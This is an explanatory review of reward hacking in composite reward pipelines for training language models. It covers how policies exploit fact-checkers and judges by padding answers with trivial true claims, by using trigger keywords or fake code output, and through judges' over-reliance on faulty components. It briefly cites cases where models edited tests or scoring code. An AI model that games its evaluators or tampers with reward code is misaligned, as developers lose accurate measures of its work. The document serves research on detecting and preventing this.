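# Reward Hacking of Retrieval, Fact-Checking and Critique Components in Composite Reward Pipelines

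## What a composite reward pipeline is

A composite reward pipeline is a group of programs and language models that together grade another language model during its training. One component may search for evidence, another may check individual claims against it, and another may write objections. A formula or a further model then combines the results into one number, the reward, and training adjusts the model being trained so that its outputs earn more reward. Developers build these pipelines mostly for long factual answers and research reports, where no simple rule can determine whether an output is good. The pipelines are vulnerable to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task any better. A wrong result from a single component can be enough to make this possible.

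### Learning from a score

A language model first learns by predicting existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own answers, an evaluator scores them, and the training process updates the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy".

To produce the score, developers can train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, or have a second language model make the choices. In mathematics and programming they often use a verifier, which is any evaluator that judges an answer correct or incorrect. A rule compares the final answer with a known solution, or a test suite runs the code. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that rule-based verifiers need problems with an accessible right answer, which many subjects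 lack.

The score, whatever its source, is a proxy for what the developers care about. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the two the proxy gap. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer. Strong optimization then pushes the policy toward unusual outputs, where the evaluator is least reliable.

Most of the systems described below train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, the evaluator scores them, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. As *RM-R1* (2025) explains, this removes the need for a separate estimate of expected reward. If seven answers out of eight score 0.5 and one scores 0.9, the average is 0.55, so the best answer has an advantage of +0.35 and each of the others −0.05. The update makes the best answer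 more likely and the others less likely. Some versions also divide by the spread of the group's rewards, which can magnify a small reward term. The update doesn't depend on why the best answer scored well, so if that answer also had the most confident tone, the update reinforces the tone along with the answer's other features.

The update trains the policy only on text that it wrote. In *CriticSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, this text consists of the reasoning, the search queries and the final answer. The training code masks out the search results.

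### One answer on its way to a score

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a pipeline at Meta that scores long factual answers during live training. In an early experiment, they asked the policy "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. This answer is a good test case because it shows what each stage of a pipeline does and how little information any one stage uses.

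A language model first splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that are true or false on their own. At this point the policy controls all the text, and in some pipelines it also controls the splitting. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training research agents that treats each stretch of text inside the policy's citation tags as one claim, so the policy decides where a cited claim starts and stops.

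In the retrieval step, Chen and colleagues' pipeline uses Google Search to find evidence documents. The policy does not write those documents, but its wording influences what the pipeline searches for. The policy has more influence over the evidence in DeepRubric's citation check, because the evidence consists of snippets from the policy's own searches and the policy chooses which ones to cite.

A checker then compares each of the policy's claims with the evidence, which someone else wrote, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. In the Wildes answer, the statements about immigration law correctly pass.

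Chen and colleagues' pipeline has no critic, but others do. A critic is a model that writes objections to an answer, for a judge or the policy to use. In this example, a competent critic would object that the answer hardly mentions Wildes. The policy controls the answer that the critic reads but not the critic's comments, although a critic may quote or paraphrase the answer and so pass the policy's words to later components.

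The judge comes last. It is the language model that issues the final score or, in this pipeline, the last part of it. Chen and colleagues' judge compares the policy's answer with one from a reference model and picks the better one. In pipelines where the judge also receives the checker's labels and the critic's comments, the policy's text can affect the judge both directly and through those labels and comments. The retriever, the checker and the critic are intermediate evaluators, meaning components whose output feeds into the final reward.

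With F supported claims out of T, the reward that Chen and colleagues settled on is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot [\text{the judge prefers the answer to the reference}]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 or 0, λ and μ are weights, and a badly formatted response gets −1 whatever it contains. The fraction measures accuracy and the logarithm rewards detail. Some invented numbers show why the last term has to be there. Let the answer about immigration law contain 40 claims, all supported, let a direct answer about Wildes contain five, four of them supported, and set λ to 0.1. The first two terms give the evasive answer about 1.35 and the direct one about 0.83. The direct answer wins only if the judge prefers it and μ is larger than 0.52. Extractor, retriever and checker can all do their jobs perfectly and the evasive answer still comes out ahead, unless something in the formula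 measures relevance and weighs enough.

### From verdicts to one number

Chen and colleagues' reward is a sum, and sums are common. DeepRubric's is the clearest example:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, about seven per question in DeepRubric. A judge grades each criterion separately on a scale from 0 to 4, with supporting evidence provided for the factual ones, and the weighted average becomes the rubric term. The format term checks for answer tags, citations, at least one tool call and blocks of reasoning. The citation term measures whether the cited snippets support the claims and how the citations are laid out. The search term increases with the number of tool calls, up to six.

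Because the reward is a sum, points from one term can make up for points missing in another. Format and search together are worth 0.3, and the policy can get all of it without any evaluator checking whether a sentence is true. To gain the same 0.3 through content, it would have to raise its rubric score from, say, 0.2 to 0.8. Zhu and colleagues adapted this design from *DR Tulu* (2025), and *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses a similar one, with weights of 0.70 for the rubric, 0.15 for citations and 0.05 each for format, search and length.

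A multiplier or gate prevents this kind of compensation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, multiplies the side terms by a factor that depends on correctness. The factor is zero for a wrong answer, about 0.31 for a half-right answer and about 0.73 for a fully right one, so good citations on a wrong answer earn nothing. The strictest variant is a binary reward, such as the one in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which depends on whether a verifier finds any contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents.

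Some direct evidence supports gating. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that uses search tools, so the judge itself was the policy. When they added a bonus for correct tool use to the reward for a correct judgment, the model searched far too much, both in training and in later evaluation. Giving the bonus only for correct judgments fixed this. But gates also have drawbacks. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares ways of controlling answer length and reports that gates with a hard threshold performed worse on continuous rewards and produced answers that were too short, while smooth multiplication kept the full task reward. A gate also makes the whole reward depend on the evaluator that measures correctness. If that evaluator accepts a wrong answer, the policy receives the reward from every other term as well.

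The remaining option is to let a judge weigh the verdicts instead of a formula. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as one that runs explicit checks, such as retrieving a document or delegating a sub-check, and uses the results to reach its verdict. Hu and colleagues' judge, OpenReward, works this way. Given a question and two answers, it chooses a search tool (Wikipedia, arXiv or the medical database PubMed), adds the result to its context, decides whether to search again, and then picks the better answer. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, which writes and runs Python code, for example to redo a calculation. Xu and colleagues trained it with a multiplicative reward that gives 0 for a wrong judgment, 0.1 for a correct one, and 1 for a correct one that also has valid format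 and tool use.

How much this kind of judge counts a retrieved page or a program's output depends on its reasoning in each case, so the judge is more flexible than a sum but harder to inspect. Hu and colleagues used OpenReward to select training data, not to score a policy live. Their results therefore show that such a judge can be accurate, but not whether it stays accurate when a policy is optimized against it.

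### Why developers go to the trouble

A single judge would be simpler and cheaper, but judges are poor at checking long factual answers from memory because they are prone to the same hallucinations as the models they grade. Hu and colleagues measured this on pairs of long answers about Wikipedia topics, science and medicine, where guessing gives 50%. Without tools, GPT-4o picked the better answer 54.1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 58.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.6%. With tools, they reached 62.8%, 63.2% and 56.5%. OpenReward, a much smaller model that Hu and colleagues trained to use tools, reached 91.3%.

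That last figure somewhat overstates how well OpenReward judges. Hu and colleagues made their test pairs by having one model answer each question with and without a source document, and they counted the answer with the document as better. OpenReward trained on pairs made the same way. On two outside benchmarks it averaged 78.5%, against 78.1% for the best judge without tools. Still, a tool-free judge trained further on the same pairs reached only 68.0% on the original test, so searching does seem to account for a good part of the gain. These models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones know more, but *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) still calls factual judging an open challenge and gives its judge web search for that reason.

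Pipelines also help in training. Chen and colleagues reduced the rate of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, while answers contained 23% more supported facts and stayed as helpful overall. To make the checking fast enough for live use, they first cut its time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds.

The components themselves can still be unreliable. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as checkers on 1,913 Japanese claims. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question, which matter most to the reader, than on supplementary ones. Accuracy also fell when the relevant passage was in a longer source or spread across several sources.

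### Three things to fool, and who does the fooling

Suppose an answer about Wildes gives a false date. The checker may mark the date as unsupported, and the judge may still prefer the answer because it is fluent. This is a failure in the judge's own reasoning, and a judge that reasons better would fix it. Alternatively, the retriever may return a page about a different person with the same name, for whom the date is right, and the checker may label the claim as supported. The judge then reasons soundly from a false premise, so better reasoning would not fix the error unless the judge repeats the search itself.

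Both cases differ from tampering with the grading process. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, where an agent exploits a flaw in what the reward measures, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The remedy for gaming is a more accurate evaluator, while the remedy for tampering is more secure software. METR, which tests frontier models, describes actual cases of tampering in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), where models modified the tests or the scoring code. A policy that can only write a text answer can't modify either, but it can still fool a checker.

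The 2018 paper also proposed having helper agents assist a human evaluator, each with a narrower task than the one being evaluated. It left open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow into larger mistakes in the agent they helped to train, or whether a well-designed process could dampen them. Composite pipelines, which became common years later, raise the same question.

Outside attackers and policies in training tend to find different flaws in an evaluator. An attacker can study the evaluator and submit any string, including gibberish that a search algorithm has tuned to score well, while a policy can find flaws only through the answers it happens to write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) concludes from earlier work that reward hacking mostly exploits surface features of meaningful text. Some flaws are open to both, such as prompt injection, in which the evaluator treats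 text in its input as an instruction or a verdict. An attacker can plant such text, and a policy can produce it by chance.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong or empty answers that an evaluator accepts. Propensity is how often the policy produces a given pattern before training has rewarded it, and exposure is the product of the two. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of judges under GRPO, a pattern that made up 4% of answers and fooled the judge 10% of the time produced about one rewarded wrong answer per training step, or about 300 over the whole run. A string that always fools the judge but that the policy never writes has an exposure of zero. An attacker could use it to do serious damage, but the policy won't learn to use it during training.

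To tell whether reward hacking has happened, developers need a held-out audit, which is a correctness check that never influences the reward. Chen and colleagues trained against a fast version of their claim checker and ran the final evaluation with the original, which they offer as partial evidence that the policy had not simply adapted to one judge. But both versions extract, search and verify in the same way, so the evaluation would not have revealed a weakness they share.

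## How training finds the weakest evaluator

A pipeline can reward a wrong answer in two ways. Either a component passes the answer and the judge agrees, or the component fails it and the judge accepts it anyway. Counting wrong answers only, the pipeline's false-positive rate (FPR) is

$$P(\text{component passes}) \times P(\text{judge accepts} \mid \text{pass}) + P(\text{component fails}) \times P(\text{judge accepts} \mid \text{fail})$$

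where P(component passes) is the component's own FPR.

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, most of the pipeline's FPR comes from wrong answers that the fact-checker passes. Suppose the checker passes 60% of wrong answers, and the judge accepts 95% of those and 5% of the wrong answers that the checker fails. The pipeline's FPR is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. Improving the checker until it passes only 10% of wrong answers lowers the FPR to 0.14. Leaving the checker alone and stopping the judge from ever accepting an answer that the checker failed lowers it only to 0.57.

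The difference between 0.95 and 0.05 measures how much the judge's verdict depends on the checker's. Here it is 0.90, so nine-tenths of any change in the checker's FPR reaches the final reward. If the judge's verdict did not depend on the checker's at all, the difference would be zero, and the checker's errors would be harmless, but the checker would also be useless. The judge can still help a great deal by checking for errors in answers that have already passed. Lowering the 0.95 to 0.5 would reduce the pipeline's FPR to 0.32.

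### How much judges trust what they are given

Some real judges rely on a component's output about as much as the invented judge does. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four models as judges of answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the cited standard and the newer one. In most conditions they also saw a line from a record of replacements, which serves as the component here. When the line was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation.

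Shah and colleagues then deleted the entries for 24 of the replacements, so the record wrongly listed the replaced documents as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of the 24 from the texts alone but caught only one with the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. In the formula's terms, the judges let through between 63% and 100% of the wrong answers the record passed and almost none of those it failed. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but also brought back false alarms.

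Judges don't always defer this much. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that they often fail to follow a supplied reference answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training. That experiment used deliberately swapped references, some of them implausible, and an implausible reference is presumably easier to reject than an ordinary database entry. So how much a judge defers probably depends on the judge, the task and the form of the verdict. Developers could measure this in their own pipeline by keeping an answer and its evidence fixed, flipping the component's verdict, and counting how often the judge's decision changes.

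### Errors that training can use

The formula describes a pipeline at one moment. Training changes the answers, and it may also change the FPR, depending on the kind of error.

If a verifier errs at random, the policy can't learn to cause the errors. A correct answer earns the reward at the true-positive rate (TPR) and a wrong one at the false-positive rate (FPR), and subtracting the group average leaves only the difference between them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the policy then learns the task, though more slowly, if TPR − FPR is positive, and that wrong answers come to dominate if it is negative. If the invented pipeline accepted 90% of correct answers and its errors were random, the difference would be 0.31. The policy would still improve, but from a signal about a third as strong as a perfect verifier's.

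Real evaluators also make systematic errors, which depend on features of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier noise, calls a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors on sums of decimal numbers, a task where exact flaws could be added to a perfect verifier. Random errors, even at a rate of 50%, mostly just delayed learning. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, and improvement stopped. A verifier that accepted anything containing the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. With "python" as the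 keyword, accuracy fell almost to zero, because the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output.

Training could collapse completely even when the FPR was low beforehand. In one comparison, the flaw with the lower error rate did more damage. The average FPR therefore predicts the outcome of training poorly, because training can steer the policy toward the answers the evaluator gets wrong. If the policy in the invented pipeline learned to satisfy the checker every time, the pipeline's FPR would rise from 0.59 to 0.95 even though the checker and the judge had not changed. But Egashira and colleagues also found a systematic flaw that the policy could not exploit in practice, and it only slowed training.

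### A small weight can steer the whole update

In versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, giving an unreliable component a small weight may not limit the damage it causes, because only the relative differences between rewards within a group count.

Suppose eight answers tie on every major term of the reward, and one also earns a side term weighted 0.1. That answer scores 0.0875 above the group average, and the group's standard deviation is about 0.035, so its advantage, the gap divided by the standard deviation, is about 2.47. If the side term had a weight of 1, the gap and the standard deviation would both be ten times larger, and the advantage would still be about 2.47.

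The side term's weight matters again when the answers differ on the major terms. If four of the eight answers earn a main reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and one of those four also earns the 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.55. The side term then raises that answer's advantage over the other three correct ones by 0.18, compared with 2.83 in the tied group.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derived the general result. They trained small models on competition mathematics without reference answers, rewarding each answer for agreeing with the majority and adding a side term *b* with a weight λ of 0.1. When all the answers in a group agree, the advantage of answer *i* is

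$$A_i = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{s_b + \epsilon/\lambda}$$

where b̄ and s_b are the average and standard deviation of the side term, and ε is a tiny constant (one millionth) that prevents division by zero. The weight λ appears only next to ε, so it has practically no effect. Without the side term, a unanimous group would produce no reward-based update at all.

This helped in Gwak and Ritter's experiments, where one version of the side term, which measured how the model's uncertainty varied along its reasoning, raised average accuracy by about two percentage points. But the arithmetic is the same when the side term comes from a flawed evaluator. DeepRubric, for example, gives the number of searches a weight of 0.1. If all the answers to a question scored the same on everything else, a version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation would push the policy toward more searching as hard as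 it ever pushes toward better content. Exact ties are rare when scores are finely graded, but near-ties have much the same effect.

Small weights can also fail simply because some reward terms are easier to earn than others. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly in under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a full score for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard benchmark by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

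Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately, then applies the weights. By that formula, the side term in the tied group would contribute about 0.25 instead of 2.47, before a final rescaling across the whole batch. Leaving out the division is riskier. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a task with tool calls, the model never learned the required format, while ordinary GRPO reached 76% correct formatting. GDPO doesn't stop the model from favoring the easier reward, since the length score still rose first under both methods.

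### Which flaw the policy finds first

An evaluator usually has many flaws, and the policy won't exploit all of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested whether they could predict which flaw the policy would exploit first. They scored each pattern by its exposure, which is propensity times false positive rate.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The only reward came from a language model that compared each answer with a reference solution. The patterns were 14 kinds of answer with no mathematical work in them, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers measured the false positive rate by submitting each pattern to each judge on 471 problems, and the propensity by sampling 4,000 answers from the starting policy at each difficulty level. They used a rule-based checker as the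 held-out audit.

Only 19 of 174,760 samples from the untouched policy fitted any of the patterns. The researchers fine-tuned this policy on a set of only its own correct answers, and three control runs that started from the result showed no exploitation in 300 steps. For the other runs, they raised the propensities by replacing some answers in the set with the patterns before fine-tuning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the set, and the shares rotated across three starting policies. This separated the two factors, because the same judge scored policies with different propensities.

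The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The table compares the scores that Lyu and colleagues could compute before training. They calculated AUROC on the 24 runs with the four core judges. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUROC |
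|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| The judge's overall accuracy | can't rank patterns | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern to appear had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity, and only the product of the two, exposure, identified it. The AUROC for FPR alone is also high, mainly because a pattern that the judge never accepts scores zero on both measures. Exposure is better than FPR alone at predicting which of several workable patterns will appear first.

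A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned to verify answers, was 97.9% accurate, but on hard problems the policy exploited it from all three starting points. The model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited it from only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

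Exposure also predicted when a pattern would take off. Each training step had 256 answers, so exposure can be expressed as the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 per step took off. The patterns that did take off collected between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before they took off.

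Ten further runs tested predictions that the researchers had recorded in advance. Six runs used only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners, and exposure was correct in all six. In the other four runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of these, and FPR alone in none. Blocking the pattern that had won the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before another pattern replaced it, so patching flaws one at a time looks unpromising.

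### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Half of the 24 core runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the other half used easier problems, which it had solved five to seven times. All the exploitation happened on the hard problems. The judges accepted 14.7% of the patterned answers on both sets, so they were no more lenient on the hard one.

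GRPO's arithmetic accounts for at least part of the difference. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, the average is *q* and the standard deviation is √(8q(1−q)/7). An accepted answer therefore has an advantage of

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On a hard prompt, the exploit may be the only accepted answer, in which case *q* is 1/8 and the exploit's advantage is 2.47. On an easy prompt where five honest answers also pass, *q* is 6/8 and the advantage is 0.54. In the actual runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers on hard prompts and almost two-thirds on easy ones, so each successful exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on the hard prompts.

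Whether training reinforces an exploit also depends on how often the exploit fails, because training favors answers that score above average. If the judge accepts an exploit half the time, training reinforces it when the judge accepts 20% of answers overall but suppresses it when the judge accepts 65%. Lyu and colleagues therefore built a second score that replaces the FPR with the expected advantage, and its AUROC was 0.993. Their hard and easy sets came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

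*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar trend without any training. In text-based games with built-in loopholes, most of the five models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, hacked more often as difficulty increased. GRPO's normalization can't explain a pattern that appears at evaluation time, so difficulty seems to increase hacking in more than one way. This is a problem for developers of composite pipelines, who build them for tasks where good answers are hard to produce.

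The comparison with the group average also explains how a second exploit can replace the first. Early on, honest and mostly wrong answers set the average, and any pattern that beats it can spread. Once one exploit fills most of the group, its acceptance rate becomes the average, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can gain ground. In one run, a pattern with an FPR of 61% began to spread at step 50, and another with an FPR of 90% replaced it starting at step 70, although the second pattern's exposure before training had been only 0.89. In a second run with the same two patterns, the policy had stopped producing the stronger one by then, so the first remained dominant. In all six runs where a later pattern took over, it had a higher FPR than the one it replaced. Exposure therefore predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, while FPR has more influence on which one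 it ends up using, provided that the policy still produces that pattern.

### From one judge to a pipeline

None of these runs contained a retriever, a checker or a critic. Applying exposure to a pipeline requires replacing the judge's FPR with the pipeline's FPR, calculated from the formula at the start, and only argument supports this substitution.

For training, the weakest evaluator is the one that errs on outputs the policy already tends to produce and whose verdicts the judge relies on. Suppose a policy invents a citation in 2% of its answers, and the checker and judge treat these answers as in the first example, with a pipeline FPR of 0.59. With 256 answers per step, about three invented citations earn a reward at each step. Suppose also that an odd string gets past the whole pipeline 95% of the time, but the policy writes it only once in 2,000 answers. The string then earns a reward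 about once in eight steps. Training would probably reinforce invented citations first, even though the string looks far worse in a test of the evaluators. Improving the checker until the pipeline's FPR was 0.14 would cut the rewards for invented citations to about 0.7 per step.

These findings may not hold in ordinary pipelines, which often give graded scores instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, and where a judge may trust a component more for some kinds of answer than for others. The experiments involved a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy, 300 training steps and patterns the researchers already knew about. In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. A larger policy might find flaws that no one had listed, and the patterns it produces on its own might not resemble the planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) comes closer to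 ordinary conditions by locating an existing test suite's false positives, task by task, before training, but a test suite is still a single evaluator.

Exposure is also less useful for comparing different training runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 coding runs with two loopholes and two model sizes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploited a loophole. Policies that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Even with the same starting policy, onset changed with the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt. It came sooner with more answers per prompt, and when training moved from easy prompts to hard ones.

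This is consistent with the exposure results, because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns that competed within one run, while Deng and colleagues compared runs with different settings. Measuring exposure before training can therefore suggest which flaw to fix first, but the step at which trouble starts depends on the whole training recipe.

### Does a better judge slow the process down?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy at Google DeepMind against a frozen, weaker judge. The reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. When they weakened the judge further, by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy learned to fool it faster. This could be because the judge was less capable or because the gap between it and the policy was wider. The experiment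 can't distinguish these explanations, since weakening the judge changed both.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by training two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of various sizes on grade-school mathematics. The judges saw no reference answers. Before training, Wang measured how well each judge could tell correct answers from wrong ones, using AUC (also called AUROC). The capability gap was the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both on a log-odds scale, so a large gap means the judge is well ahead of the policy.

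In two comparisons that Wang had specified in advance, the policy whose judge was further ahead of it reached the main threshold for hacking sooner. If the gap set the speed, that policy should have taken at least as long as the other. In the first comparison, the smaller policy, with a gap of 2.40 to its 3-billion-parameter judge, reached the threshold after about 26 steps. The larger policy, with a gap of 1.49 to its 7-billion-parameter judge, took about 90. In the second comparison, the pair with the larger gap took 19 steps and the other took 37.

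These two results are evidence against the gap as the explanation, but they don't establish that the judge's ability determines how quickly hacking begins. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the onset of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.18 to 0.92) and 0.15 with the gap (−0.52 to 0.72). Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study hardly covers the situation that Kenton and colleagues examined.

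The evidence is better on how far the hacking goes. Wang measured this as the rise in the judge's false positive rate divided by the largest rise possible, averaged over steps 101 to 150. Judges with a higher AUC were hacked less (a correlation of −0.69, with an interval that excludes zero). With the smaller policy, the measure was 0.98 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.82 for the 3-billion one and 0.37 for the 7-billion one. Size was a poor guide across model families, though. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge reached 0.85, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge reached 0.67.

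Even the best of these judges accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end, and no combination raised the policy's average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip, such as 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, rather than strange strings.

Wang's judges had to assess each answer by themselves, and a more able judge clearly helped. In a composite pipeline, a judge's ability helps only if the judge still uses it after a component has passed an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro could spot 23 of Shah and colleagues' 24 outdated citations on its own, but it caught only one when the record marked them as valid.

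## Exploiting the fact-checker

Fact-checkers in reward pipelines usually extract claims, label each one and combine the labels into a score, as in the Leon Wildes example. FActScore does this using evidence from Wikipedia, and VeriScore uses web search. Researchers built both to evaluate finished models and later used them as rewards.

In that example, the checker correctly passed the claims about immigration law, but the score was still misleading because it also depends on which statements are extracted and how much weight the formula gives each one.

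### Padding an answer with true claims

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can raise its FActScore, the percentage of its claims that Wikipedia supports, by making trivial or repetitive claims. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct to write biographies in two styles, one full of trivially true statements and the other repeating easy facts in different words. The model's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%, while the trivial ones scored 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2, a far weaker model, reached 82.2% after the same training on trivial text.

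Their remedy, Core, is a filter between extraction and labeling. It gives each claim a weight of −log *p*, where *p* is the estimated probability of the claim given facts that hold for nearly any subject, such as "this is a person". It then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight, provided that no claim in the set implies another. A paraphrase therefore adds nothing, and a claim that is true of nearly anyone adds almost nothing. The filter cut the scores of the trivial biographies to 36.2% and of the repetitive ones to 21.9%, while the ordinary ones lost only 4.4 points. But Jiang and colleagues trained their models to write trivial and repetitive biographies on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how readily a policy would learn to do so without such training.

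True claims about the wrong subject are harder to filter out. "Garden designers consider the soil type" is neither a paraphrase nor a fact about every person, so Core would probably keep it unless it also checked relevance. SAFE, another claim-checking method, includes a relevance check. According to Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, VeriScore's developers objected that this check also removed many legitimate claims, and VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim.

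The reward behind the Leon Wildes example, which Chen and colleagues designed at Meta, uses VeriScore to count claims. Amatya and colleagues call this method FactGRPO. Its accuracy term is F/(T+1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. If an answer makes ten claims and the evidence supports nine, the term is 9/11, or 0.82. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises it to 19/21, or 0.90, although the reader learns nothing more about the question.

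A short calculation shows when adding a claim pays. If the new claim has probability *p* of being supported, the expected term becomes (F+*p*)/(T+2), which is larger than before exactly when

$$p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

The policy gains by adding any claim whose chance of passing is above the answer's current score, and by dropping any claim whose chance is below it. Padding therefore raises the score most when the relevant claims are unlikely to pass. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, the untrained model's biographies averaged about 28 claims, of which 12 had support. Adding ten true claims about something else to such an answer raises its score from 0.41 to 0.56.

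Chen and colleagues set the weight of the detail term to zero in their main model, so only the judge's preference, worth 0.1, can offset the reward gained by padding. In the first example, adding ten irrelevant claims gains 0.087, so padding slightly lowers the total reward if it makes the answer lose the judge's preference. Adding fourteen gains 0.102, which raises the total reward even if the answer loses that preference. In the weaker biography, six irrelevant claims are enough to do this.

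Chen and colleagues tested each term by training with and without it, and the results mostly match these incentives. They measured precision (the share of claims with support) and had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The figures are averages over six benchmarks.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Answers GPT-4o preferred to the original's |
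|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy, detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy, relevance (0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Accuracy, detail (0.1), relevance (0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The run that rewarded accuracy and detail but not relevance had the highest precision, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers least often. Chen and colleagues read these answers and found general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term fixed this, even though enough padding could still have outweighed it. Perhaps the policy didn't learn to pad that much because a little padding would have lost the judge's preference without adding enough reward to make up for it. A larger detail weight brought the problem back.

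### The attempt to reproduce FactGRPO

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported that they could not fully reproduce FactGRPO or any of four other methods for making models more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH. They reproduced FLAME's gain in accuracy, but not its finding that the gain came without a loss of helpfulness. FactAlign's released model improved on the model it was trained from, but a retrained version did not.

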